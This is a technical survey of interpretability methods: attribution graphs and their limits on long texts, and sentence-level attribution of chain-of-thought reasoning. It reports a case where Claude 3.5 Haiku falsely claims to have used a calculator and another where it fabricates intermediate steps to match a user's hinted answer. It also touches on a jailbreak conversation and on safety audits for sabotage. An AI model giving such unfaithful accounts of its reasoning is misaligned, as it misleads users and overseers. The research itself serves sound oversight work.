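At the default settings, pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and about 99.8% of the edges, although Ameisen's team notes that these figures depend on prompt length. For a 5,000-token prompt, removing 90% of the nodes would leave more than 117,000. Getting down to 55 would mean keeping about one in 21,000 of the original nodes.

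A graph with 55 nodes might be fine for a question about a long contract if the answer depends on one clause, because most of the other tokens would have little influence. But if the question is whether the contract favours the buyer, the answer may draw on small effects from every page, and the graph would leave most of them out.

### Long chains of inference

To explain how an answer came about, a researcher traces back from one node to the nodes that activated it, then to the nodes that activated those. Error nodes have no inputs, so part of the trail ends at each step. Suppose that features and prompt tokens account for the same share of the input at every node. The share of influence that a researcher can still trace then shrinks as follows:

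| Explained at each step | After 2 steps | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% |

The first row is close to the completeness of 0.80 in the "telephone" example. To keep half of the influence over ten steps, features and tokens would have to account for about 93% of the input at each step.

This model is simple, and real errors are probably spread less evenly. Error nodes dominated the graph for the scrambled jailbreak, while a sentence of common words may have few. If errors cluster, researchers could trace some long chains to the end and would lose others at the first step. The percentages also don't measure the chance that an investigation succeeds. Someone who loses a fifth of the influence at a node can still follow the rest and may well find the main mechanism there, but the graph doesn't show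 whether the missing fifth was important.

Measured path lengths probably understate the problem. With a CLT, the average path on one prompt had 2.3 links. Ameisen and colleagues average only over paths that reach back to the prompt's tokens, and they weight each path by the product of the shares along it. Errors reduce that weight at every link. If they take 20% each time, a ten-link path will have about a sixth of the weight of a two-link path that mattered equally in the model. The short average may therefore partly reflect which paths the CLT can follow, as well as its tendency to merge or skip steps.

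Every edge in these chains leads to a later layer, so a chain in the 18-layer model can't have more than about 18 edges. If a problem takes more consecutive steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down an intermediate result and continue from it in a later pass.

### Long outputs

At one to two hours per graph, an experienced researcher would need 2,000 to 4,000 hours, or one to two years of full-time work, to understand every token in a 2,000-token output. This total is optimistic, because the time per graph was estimated from much shorter prompts.

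In these models, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so later tokens don't change the features at earlier positions or the edges between them. Researchers could therefore compute these features and edges once for the finished text and reuse them for every output token. But each output token depends on a different part of this shared network, so researchers would still have to prune and interpret the graph separately for each one.

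A researcher has to choose which tokens to trace. Suppose a model solves a problem about boxes of pens by writing "12 × 8 = 96. 96 − 15 = 81. So 81 pens are left." The final 81 gives the answer, but the model may have copied it from the previous sentence, and the graph would then show little more than an edge from one 81 to the other. The first 81 is a better choice for studying how the model subtracts. To find out why the model multiplied 12 by 8, the researcher might need to trace the multiplication sign, or an earlier token if the model had already settled on multiplying.

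The trace also stops at each number the model has written. In the graph for the first 81, "96" is part of the prompt, so it has an embedding node, and the trace ends there just as it would if a user had typed the number. Both scores treat a path that ends at "96" as explained, although it doesn't show how the model got 96. Some other paths may lead back through features on the tokens just before "96". If they don't, the researcher has to make a separate graph for "96" and join the two.

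Losses would also compound across the joined graphs. If a chain of thought had five such links, and each graph had the replacement score of 0.61 from the "telephone" example, only about 8% of the influence would be traceable from the answer back to the original question. This again assumes that the losses are independent.

Some behaviour has no single token that is suitable to trace. A model might turn against a proposal over several paragraphs, each sentence a little more critical than the last. A graph for the word "however" would show why that word was likely at that point, but the model could have expressed the same doubt with "but", or two sentences later. One response is to trace several tokens and combine the results, as *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) does to get compact graphs for whole sentences.

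Merging graphs from one long output would require deciding which nodes play the same role, which feature splitting makes harder. The same problem arises when merging graphs from separate prompts. Lindsey and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, for example, but doesn't directly show how it adds any two numbers. They suggest that future methods could merge graphs from many prompts to find the general procedure.

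### Averaging over a whole turn

A more radical way to shorten the graph is to stop giving each token its own features. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, use one set of features for each turn of a conversation, meaning one message from the user or the assistant. They average the residual stream over the turn's tokens,

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t$$

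where $T$ is the set of tokens in the turn, and train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to describe that average with about 128 active features. Averaging blurs whatever varies from word to word and keeps what persists, such as the topic or tone.

The number of nodes then depends on the number of turns. For a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens, with SAEs at four layers, Der and colleagues calculate about 5,000 nodes, compared with about 128,000 if every token has its own. The edge from feature $A$ in one turn to feature $B$ in another is

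$$W_{A \to B} = a_A \cdot \frac{1}{|T_A|}\sum_{t \in T_A} \hat{d}_A \cdot g_t$$

Here $a_A$ is the activity of $A$ in its turn, and $\hat{d}_A$ is the direction $A$ writes to in the residual stream. The gradient $g_t$ measures how much the average input to $B$ would change with the residual stream at token $t$. As with the SAE graphs for attention, this is an approximation, and it is most accurate for small changes.

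Averaged features can reveal properties that don't belong to any single word. One reply in a collection of chatbot conversations wrongly claimed that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. When the open model Qwen2.5-7B processed this reply, the averaged features included one for wrong answers to this type of puzzle. The strongest features from an ordinary SAE were about digits and numerical reasoning, and the researchers found none for the mistake.

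But the averages lose detail that a reasoning trace may depend on. In one test, a language model read a list of features and had to pick the matching text from ten candidates. It succeeded 95% of the time with ordinary features, chosen by their peak activity, and 74% with averaged ones. When the researchers used the averaged SAE to reconstruct individual tokens, its normalised error was 1.8, which is worse than the error of 1 that an SAE would get by always outputting zero.

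One graph traces Qwen's activity on a 14-turn conversation from the same collection, in which a chatbot first refused requests, then complied, and finally produced repetitive text. The graph started with 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges, and pruning at the usual thresholds left about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges. This reduced the nodes by a factor of about 6 and the edges by a factor of about 95, well below the factors of 10 and 500 typical of the CLT graphs. Influence may be more spread out in a long conversation, or averaged features may be harder to prune, but one graph is not enough to tell which.

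To make this graph readable, the researchers built a smaller one from it by hand. It runs from the repetitive text back to a feature for jailbreak prompts, and from there to features for nuclear weapons and AI safety disclaimers in earlier turns. When they repeated this with ordinary features summed over each turn, the trace led instead to features for chemical names and the data format JSON. The contrast is encouraging, but it comes from one conversation and a route the researchers chose themselves.

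They tested individual edges on 300 shorter conversations of two, four or six turns. For the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, they pushed along the source feature's direction at every token in its turn and measured the effect on the target. The effect nearly always had the predicted sign, but its size matched the edge's strength less well as conversations got longer, and less well for averaged features than for ordinary ones.

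Completeness and replacement scores, however, rose with conversation length. Der and colleagues suggest that longer conversations may spread the computation over more features, or that the prompt's tokens may account for a smaller share of the influence. A longer text can raise a graph's scores even as its edges become worse predictors, so the scores alone are a poor guide to how well tracing works on long texts.

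Another test used a 12-paragraph system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), with each paragraph on a different subject. The researchers asked eight questions, each related to one paragraph, and measured that paragraph's share of the influence attributed to the whole system prompt. In every case the share was higher than with a neutral question, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. The mathematics paragraph's share, for example, rose from 6.2% to 7.0% when the question was a multiplication. The paragraph about the assistant's identity had a 20.2% share even with the neutral question, so the paragraph with the largest share was often not the one related to the question.

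A whole chain of thought may fall within a single assistant turn, and averaging over that turn would merge the steps and lose their order. The method works with any division of the text, so researchers could average over sentences or paragraphs instead, but they would still have to choose a division that keeps the steps separate.

### How far tracing has reached

Researchers can now trace much larger models than the one in the first published graphs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists attribution graphs among the tools tried in the alignment assessment, which looked for problems such as sabotage and awareness of being tested. Opus 4.6 is a frontier model released in February 2026, less than a year after the graphs of Haiku, a lightweight model. The assessment shows that attribution graphs can help assess the safety of a frontier model, but it isn't evidence that they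 can cover a long transcript.

Work on open models still uses short inputs and strict limits on graph size. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses graphs to predict whether model-written code is correct, traced a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on one processor. It kept at most 8,192 feature nodes and skipped prompts longer than 550 characters, roughly 140 tokens of ordinary English. At Haiku's rate of 235 active features per token, 8,192 nodes would cover all the active features for only about 35 tokens. Gemma's transcoders have a different rate, but any fixed limit leaves fewer nodes per token as the prompt grows.

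*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the method to Gemma 3, which takes images as well as text, and limited each graph to 7,500 feature nodes. A graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on an H100. At that speed, 2,000 separate graphs would take about 28 days, although reusing edges could shorten this.

Draye's sparse-attention method may help with longer texts because it reduces the number of links between tokens that researchers have to explain in a graph. In a preliminary experiment, Draye and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to handle up to 8,192 tokens with about 0.4% of its attention links active. On two tests of finding information in a long text, the model scored 91.9% and 92.2%, compared with 91.8% and 92.5% for an ordinary version.

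In a long text, even a small percentage of the possible links can be a large number. An attention head has about 34 million possible links over 8,192 tokens, and 0.4% of them is about 134,000. At 512 tokens, the length Draye and colleagues used for OLMo-7B, a similar share is fewer than 600. The experiment shows that a model can find information in a long text with a small share of its links, but it didn't test whether a person could follow them. Draye and colleagues call interpretability at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens "an open challenge for the field".

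## Attributing an answer across a written chain of thought

An attribution graph explains only one token of a reasoning trace, so several groups have stopped tracing features and instead measure how much each sentence or span of text in the trace influenced what the model wrote later. This method can cover a complete trace, but it doesn't describe the model's internal steps.

### How a trace differs from a forward pass

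A forward pass is deterministic, so the same text always gives the same probabilities for the next token. But when a model writes out its reasoning, it picks each token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the next pass on the longer text. One unlikely token near the start can therefore change everything after it.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model from DeepSeek. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 maths problems and chose ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The prompt for each problem was the same every time, so whether the model answered correctly depended only on random sampling.

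*Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) writes the probability of a trace $C$ and an answer $A$ to a question $Q$ as a product of two factors. Adding up over all possible traces gives the probability of the answer:

$$p(A \mid Q) = \sum_C p(C \mid Q)\; p(A \mid C, Q)$$

Suppose a model uses one method in 60% of its traces and gets the right answer in 90% of those. In the other 40%, it uses a worse method and is right 30% of the time. When it uses the better method and answers correctly, we might want to know how the answer followed from the trace, or why the model used that method. An attribution graph for the answer token addresses only the first question, because the trace is already part of the model's input.

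*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between influence within one fixed trace, which the paper calls local, and influence on the whole range of traces a model might write. The two can differ because a sentence may be essential to the trace that contains it even if the model would have reached the same answer without it by another route.

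### Resampling from each sentence

Bogdan and colleagues measured influence on the range of possible traces by having the model repeatedly regenerate the rest of a trace. They started from 20 traces, one correct and one incorrect for each of the ten problems, which averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. They chose sentences as units because a sentence often contains one step of reasoning, while a paragraph may contain several.

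To test a sentence $S_i$, they cut the trace just before it and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times. They did the same from just after it. If the sentence matters, the two sets of answers should differ. Their measure is

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $A$ is the final answer when the trace contains $S_i$, and $A'$ is the answer when the model writes another sentence $T_i$ in its place. $D_{KL}$, the KL divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. If there are only two possible answers, and the model gives the right one 80% of the time with $S_i$ and 50% of the time with $T_i$, the importance is about 0.22.

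The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ requires the new sentence to differ in meaning from the old one. After a plan to multiply 12 by 8, the model will write "12 × 8 = 96" in nearly every continuation, and those continuations can't be used to estimate what would happen without that sentence. The researchers compared the sentences with a small embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and discarded the more similar half of all pairs. For some sentences this left fewer than ten usable continuations, too few for a reliable estimate.

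By this measure, the most influential sentences were those in which the model planned or managed its uncertainty, for instance by doubting a result and going back. They had more influence than calculations or recalled facts, although calculations were the most common type, at about a third of all sentences. The same pattern appeared in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the same questions.

A test used in earlier research takes less compute but undervalues early decisions. It interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately, so a good plan doesn't help because the model can't carry it out first. This test gives a different ranking, in which calculations matter most.

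One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. In the trace that Bogdan and colleagues examined most closely, the model was initially heading for 20, and the accuracy of its continuations fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 it began converting the number to decimal instead, and accuracy rose sharply. Forced answers didn't show this change because the model hadn't done the conversion yet.

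The choice of problems probably helps sentences that express plans and doubts stand out. The researchers kept only problems with an uncertain outcome, and within each trace they ignored everything after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer. On an easy problem, no sentence could score highly, because the model would get the answer right whatever it wrote.

The method also takes a lot of compute. At 100 continuations per sentence, an average trace needs about 14,400 continuations. If the typical continuation covers half the trace, the model has to generate roughly 30 million tokens to explain a trace of 4,208 tokens. Stopping once the answer has settled reduces this, but the compute would still be hard to justify for routine monitoring.

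### Combining many traces in one graph

The same continuations can show how sentences influence one another. For each later sentence of the original trace, Bogdan and colleagues measured how often a sentence with a similar meaning appeared in continuations with and without $S_i$, and took the difference between the two rates as the influence of $S_i$ on that later sentence. The results from thousands of traces combine into one graph, with the sentences of the original trace as its nodes. The team released a tool that draws these graphs.

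In another of their problems, the model had to work out how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. The model calculated the difference as 187 − 98 = 89. Writing this down raised the chance of the remark "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" by 0.24. The remark in turn raised by 0.32 the chance that the model would go through each step again. Influence can also be negative. Adding up the 4s earlier in the trace lowered by 0.22 the chance that the model would later recheck the hundreds place. The model's final answer was still wrong.

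A merged graph like this depends on which sentences are counted as the same. The embedding model may treat "96 − 15 = 81" and "96 − 15 = 71" as near duplicates, although the second is wrong. The graph also has no node for a line of reasoning that appears in many continuations but not in the original trace.

### Attention between sentences

Bogdan and colleagues looked for signs of the same structure inside the model. They averaged each attention head's weights over all pairs of tokens in two sentences, then measured how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Most heads spread their attention widely, but some, which the researchers call receiver heads, concentrated it on a few sentences. Which heads did this was fairly consistent across problems. Plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks received most of the receiver heads' attention.

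To test whether receiver heads matter for reasoning, the team switched off large numbers of heads and measured accuracy on 32 problems. With no heads switched off, accuracy was 64%.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without random heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

The difference at 512 heads was statistically significant, but 512 is more than a quarter of the model's heads, and losing that many does great damage whichever heads they are. The attention a sentence received from receiver heads also correlated only weakly (0.22) with its effect in the resampling test. A sentence's position in the trace affects how much attention it gets, which complicates the comparison.

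The researchers then blocked all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. In the trace about binary digits, this method linked the decision to recheck the first answer (sentence 12) to the statement that 20 and 19 conflicted (sentence 43), and later to the explanation of the conflict (sentence 66).

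Resampling measures a sentence's total effect, including its effect on the text the model writes after it. Suppressing attention to a sentence leaves the written text unchanged, so the researchers use it to estimate direct effects. These effects are only loosely direct, because the tokens in between also lose access to the suppressed sentence. This changes their internal activity, and later sentences can still attend to them.

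The two measures agreed only modestly. Their correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 traces but averaged 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart. Some disagreement is natural, since one measures total effects and the other direct effects, and resampling adds noise. But a correlation this low means the two methods will often rank the links between sentences differently.

A linear classifier trained on the last layer's activations can also predict a sentence's type. It sorted sentences into the eight categories with a score of 0.71, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4o assigned the categories from the text alone, so this result doesn't establish that activations contain more than the text does. Predicting a sentence's category is also a different task from predicting its importance.

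### Adding up direct and indirect influence

A short trace shows how far apart direct and indirect influence can be. Suppose a model receives the question "A shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens. It sells 15 pens, so how many are left?" and writes four sentences:

1. I'll find the total and then subtract the pens sold.
2. 12 × 8 = 96.
3. 96 − 15 = 81.
4. So 81 pens are left.

Each row of the table divides the direct influence on one written sentence among everything that came before it. The numbers are invented.

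| Influence on | Question, first part | Question, second part | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | | | |
| Sentence 2 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 | | |
| Sentence 3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | |
| Sentence 4 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The plan in sentence 1 has a direct influence of 0.05 on the conclusion. But it also acts through sentence 2 (0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04), through sentence 3 (0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16), and through both in turn (0.40 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.16). Its total influence is 0.41, about eight times its direct influence.

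*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) does this calculation for real traces. Its method, CAGE, starts with any existing technique that scores how strongly earlier text affects a generated token or sentence. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and scales the scores for each generated token or sentence to sum to one. It then adds up the influence along paths of every length, using the same matrix formula that Ameisen and colleagues use to find the influential nodes in a circuit-tracing graph.

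Walker and Ewetz also call their graph an attribution graph, but its nodes are pieces of text instead of features. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction rather than a picture of the model's internal computation.

Earlier methods of this kind counted only the direct influence of the question on the output. In the pens example, they would give the first part of the question no credit for the conclusion, although the model couldn't have got 96 without it. Summing over paths gives the first part 0.48 and the second part 0.52.

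Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using five scoring techniques. In one test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into short maths problems and checked whether the credit fell fairly evenly on the relevant ones. CAGE did better than direct influence alone in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%. The gains were largest for techniques that measure the effect of removing or replacing a sentence. Gains for gradient-based techniques were small and sometimes slightly negative. Even the best result covered only about 64% of the relevant sentences, though the right share of credit for a relevant sentence might be more or less than an equal one.

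In a second test, they deleted the parts of the prompt that had received the most credit and measured how quickly the original output became less likely. CAGE did better than the other methods in every comparison on all three datasets, with average improvements of 11% to 16%.

Making each row sum to one keeps the calculation stable but removes information about how strongly a sentence depends on earlier ones. If deleting either of two earlier sentences barely changes a later one, their weights still add up to 1, just as they would if the later sentence depended heavily on both. Setting negative scores to zero removes inhibition, such as the effect of the early sum that made a recheck less likely in the page-number problem. When Walker and Ewetz allowed negative values without rescaling, the totals grew uncontrollably and changed sign along the paths. CAGE must also run the underlying scoring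 technique for the whole generated text, so the computation it needs depends mainly on that technique.

### Why reasoning tokens absorb the credit

In the last row of the pens table, 95% of the direct influence on the conclusion comes from the trace and 5% from the question. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in Qwen3-8B on a task that requires finding several facts in a long text. When the model reasoned before answering, a standard attribution method placed about 80% of the credit on the reasoning tokens, and more than 90% as the reasoning got longer. The 10% of input tokens given the most credit included 26% of the words that held the needed facts when the model answered directly, but under 10% of them when it reasoned first.

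We can trace the answer to the reasoning tokens, then trace those tokens to their own sources. A standard method handles one target token at a time, so with $M$ target tokens in a context of $N$ tokens, the work grows with $M \times N$.

Pan and colleagues reduce the work with a method called FlashTrace, which treats all the target tokens as one group. In an attention head, the contribution of source token $j$ to target token $i$ is an attention weight $\alpha_{i,j}$ times a vector $v_j$ that depends only on the source. The contribution to a whole group of targets $S$ is therefore

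$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{i,j}\, v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{i,j}$$

FlashTrace first adds up the attention weights, then calculates the compute-heavy vector $v_j$ only once, however many targets there are. Pan and colleagues say the computation therefore grows in proportion to $N$ instead of $M \times N$.

It then scores each source by how much smaller the group's combined vector would be without it. If $Y$ is that vector and $Z$ is the source's contribution, the score is

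$$\max\big(0,\; \lVert Y \rVert_1 - \lVert Y - Z \rVert_1\big)$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the sizes of a vector's entries. For example, if $Y = (3, 1)$ and $Z = (2, 0)$, the score is 4 − 2 = 2. If $Z = (-1, 0)$, removing it would make the vector larger, so the score is zero. FlashTrace therefore loses inhibition, as CAGE does.

The first pass explains the answer. The second explains the reasoning tokens, each weighted by the credit it received in the first pass. More passes are possible, but Pan and colleagues used only two in their main experiments because they found a second pass was usually enough.

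Two rounds wouldn't be enough in the pens example. Two rounds of the same arithmetic assign 0.08 to the first part of the question and 0.32 to the second, and leave 0.60 on the trace, whereas summing over all paths gave 0.48 and 0.52. Real passes through the network are more complicated than this table, but the example shows that a chain of several calculations may need more than two rounds.

With 5,000 target tokens, FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds, while the fastest alternative took more than 38 minutes. Grouping tokens reduces accuracy somewhat. On a set of multi-step questions, an exhaustive method that traced every token separately scored 6% to 10% better than FlashTrace but took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.72.

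FlashTrace's advantage in finding the right input varied with the task. When the model had to follow a chain of variable assignments, FlashTrace recovered between 51% and 76% of the relevant input tokens, and no other method recovered more than about 25%. On competition maths problems, it did only slightly better than the strongest alternative. Pan and colleagues note that their scores measure how much of a token's information reaches the target, not the token's causal effect. They rely on separate deletion tests to connect the two.

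### Removing one piece at a time

Wei and colleagues' method, AttriCoT, needs only the probabilities a model assigns to text. It divides the question and the trace into units, which could be sentences, and removes one unit at a time. After each removal, the model reads the remaining text in a single forward pass, which gives the probability of every later unit as originally written. The score of unit $t$ is the average log probability of its tokens, and AttriCoT fits this score with a linear model:

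$$\text{score}_t = \sum_s \alpha_{s,t}\, \mathbb{I}(x_s) + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\, \mathbb{I}(y_\tau) + \gamma_t + u_t$$

Each $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if it is missing. The $x_s$ are the units of the question and the $y_\tau$ are the earlier units of the output. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the influences of these units on unit $t$. The term $\gamma_t$ is a constant, and $u_t$ covers everything else.

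When the program removes only one unit at a time, each coefficient equals the drop in the score, unless the fit includes a penalty for large coefficients. If removing "12 × 8 = 96" lowers the score of "96 − 15 = 81" from −0.2 to −1.1, the influence is 0.9. One pass measures the effect of a removal on all later units, so the number of passes grows in proportion to the number of units. A trace of 144 sentences with a three-sentence question takes 147 passes, plus one for the original text. Resampling the same trace would take about 14,400 continuations, which the model has to write token by token.

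Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four open reasoning models with 8 or 14 billion parameters and five sets of questions in maths, science, logic and general knowledge. For each unit, they removed up to 20% of the earlier units, starting with those ranked most influential, and measured how far the unit's log probability fell. These are the results for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where a higher score is better:

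| Model | AttriCoT | Attention suppression | Best ranking by a prompted language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Llama-8B | 231.0 | 195.6 | 135.8 |
| DS-Qwen-14B | 216.7 | 181.8 | 153.5 |
| DS-Qwen3-8B | 138.6 | 123.4 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 166.6 | 161.3 | 72.1 |

Attention suppression in this comparison is the technique from *Thought Anchors*. AttriCoT beat it by 3% to 19% here, and also beat it in nearly all the other comparisons. But the test favors AttriCoT, because it removes text and measures the fall in log probability, which is how AttriCoT ranks the units. Attention suppression leaves the text in place and measures a different change. The gap to the last column is much harder to explain by this bias, and it suggests that reading a trace is a poor guide to which sentences the model depended on.

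Removing one unit at a time fails when two units contain the same information. If a trace states the total of 96 twice, the model can still reach its answer when either sentence is removed, so both appear unimportant. Removing both would reveal the dependence, but a linear model can't represent an effect that appears only when both are missing. Wei and colleagues also removed random pairs of units, which doubled the computation and improved the results slightly. Reasoning models often restate and recheck their results, so this problem may be common in long traces.

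### Does removing a sentence create unnatural text?

If "12 × 8 = 96" is removed from the pens trace, the next sentence subtracts 15 from a number that hasn't appeared. The model may then assign that sentence a lower probability because the text no longer makes sense, even if it hadn't used the missing sentence in the way the score implies. Suppressing attention has a similar effect, and Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that it makes the model process information unlike what it normally encounters.

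This objection applies only weakly to resampling, because the model generates every continuation itself and nothing is missing. When the model's continuations nearly always mean the same thing, filtering for different meanings favours less typical ones, but these are still sentences the model might have generated.

The objection is harder to answer for methods that keep the later text fixed. Replacing the missing sentence with a fluent alternative doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model would probably have continued differently after the alternative, and the existing later sentences may contradict it.

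The CAGE results partly test whether unnatural replacement text distorts the scores. One of the five scoring techniques replaces a sentence with a run of end-of-text markers, which is very unnatural. Another, ReAGent, replaces it with words predicted by a second language model, to keep the input closer to ordinary text. With CAGE, the two techniques scored similarly at finding the relevant sentences in maths problems on all four models, such as 0.420 and 0.437 on the smallest Llama. So the unnatural markers don't seem to have done much harm on these short problems. But the test concerned sentences in the question, and removing a step from the middle of a long argument could be more disruptive.

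Tests that score a method by deleting text can't resolve this question because they have the same weakness. A method will score well if it picks the sentences whose removal most disrupts the model's output.

### The same influence from different computations

A score of 0.50 for the influence of "12 × 8 = 96" on "96 − 15 = 81" could come from a model that subtracts digit by digit, or from one that combines an estimate of the result with a separate calculation of the last digit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does for addition. Part of the score might come from the format, if one finished equation makes another more likely. Changing 96 to 97 would help separate the number's effect from the format's, but it wouldn't reveal how the model subtracts.

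The same ambiguity affects patterns across whole traces. Wei and colleagues found that the question's influence is high at the start of a trace, falls as the model builds on its own work, and generally peaks again between about 50% and 80% of the way through. They interpret the second peak as the model checking its answer against the question, and plan further work to confirm this. But a model that only repeated the question's numbers while writing up its answer might produce the same peak. To tell checking from repetition, researchers would have to examine the forward passes that produced the sentences at the peak, for instance with a feature-level graph of a single step.

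## Circuit graphs for single steps of a reasoning trace

A model that writes "cos(x) = 0.8" may have calculated the number, guessed it, or picked it to fit an answer it already had. Sentence-level influence scores can't always distinguish these cases, but a feature-level graph of the token "8" sometimes can. Researchers first read such graphs by hand, one step at a time. Two groups have since computed graphs for many steps and given them to trained classifiers.

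### Written arithmetic in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced a step in each of three short maths answers by Haiku. They wanted to know whether the written reasoning was faithful, meaning that it matched how Haiku actually got the result. (Mechanistic faithfulness is a different property, which concerns the replacement model.)

The first answer required the square root of 0.64. The graph showed Haiku taking the square root of 64, so the written step matched the internal path.

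The other two required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't compute directly. In one, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation. Haiku was probably guessing, but the researchers can't rule out that it did a computation their features missed.

In the other, the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. Haiku's solution multiplied the cosine by 5, and Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8. In the graph, features for the user's 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 fed into features for 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, and these promoted the "8". Haiku had worked backward from the user's answer to the intermediate value that would produce it.

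The researchers tested this graph by suppressing each group of features. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 moved Haiku's answer away from 0.8. They also varied the user's suggested answer in both this prompt and the square-root prompt. In the cosine prompt, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the suggested answer. In the square-root prompt, Haiku always found that √64 is 8 and ended with the correct answer, despite some second-guessing.

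Changing the user's suggestion shows, without a graph, that the cosine answer depends on the hint. The graph also shows how Haiku used the hint, but not why, because that depends on attention. Lindsey and colleagues admit that the example is somewhat artificial and that they had a clear guess about the result beforehand, so the test was easier than auditing an unfamiliar trace. They suggest looking for signs of unfaithful reasoning that recur across prompts and that an automated classifier could use.

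### Why a reasoning model writes "Wait"

Reasoning models write much longer traces than these. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, studied R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by training the maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the traces of a larger reasoning model. They kept the MLPs of the original maths model and trained a transcoder at each layer to supply only what the reasoning training had changed:

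$$\text{MLP}_{base}(x) + T(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{reasoning}(x)$$

Here $T$ is the transcoder, also called an adapter. The change was much easier to imitate than a whole MLP. The replacement model's top next token differed from the reasoning model's at 13.6% of positions with an average of 0.1 active features per layer and token, and at 9.2% with 10. The replacement model could also write coherent solutions thousands of tokens long, and it typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy that the reasoning training had added. Researchers can therefore test a feature's effect on a whole trace instead of a single token. But the original MLPs remain unexplained, as do any changes the training made to attention.

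Hu and colleagues then traced one token in the solution to a competition problem. After about 1,100 tokens, the model had reached the correct sum, 70, and its most likely next token was "Wait". The largest contributions to this prediction came from features that promote words of hesitation. Some of their input came from features active only on formatting tokens in the prompt, such as the marker that opens the user's turn. The graph had no meaningful edge from the "70" and no features for checking a result or expressing doubt. Graphs for other uses of "Wait" looked similar.

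So the model may have written "Wait" out of habit, without noticing a problem. But the lack of a check in the graph doesn't prove this. The graph has no nodes for what the original MLPs compute, so a check done there would appear only as an edge from the tokens it used. The edges are also approximate, because they come from RelP, and a check that worked by redirecting attention might not appear at all.

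To test the explanation over whole responses, the researchers removed 4,812 features that promote hesitation words and 811 that respond to the prompt's format, out of about 229,000. This cut "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 uses per 1,000 tokens and shortened the average response from 7,800 to 3,500 tokens. Part of this result is unsurprising, because the researchers had chosen most of these features for promoting hesitation words.

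A more informative test added the features to a model that combined the reasoning model's attention with the original MLPs and almost never hesitated. Adding only the format features raised the rate of "wait" to 0.2, and adding only the hesitation features raised it to 1.5. Adding both groups raised it to 8.2, which supports the connection between them in the graph.

Removing the two groups left accuracy unchanged on three of four benchmarks and lowered it from 26% to 20% on AIME25, a set of competition problems. Much of the hesitation therefore seems unnecessary. But this doesn't contradict Bogdan and colleagues' finding that sentences expressing doubt strongly influence the answer. A "Wait" written out of habit can still lead the model to recheck its work and find a mistake.

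### Following an answer back through a trace

*GraphGhost* (Dai, Long and colleagues, 2025) automates tracing an answer back past the numbers the model has already written. Its program traces the final answer, then each token of the model's reasoning that contributed to it, and repeats this until only tokens from the question remain. It then merges the graphs from all these traces into one.

In a trace by Qwen3-0.6B that ended in 14, some of the contributing numbers, such as 30 and 28, were copied from the question, and others continued a count of the steps. The "1" in "14" came partly from the "=" before it.

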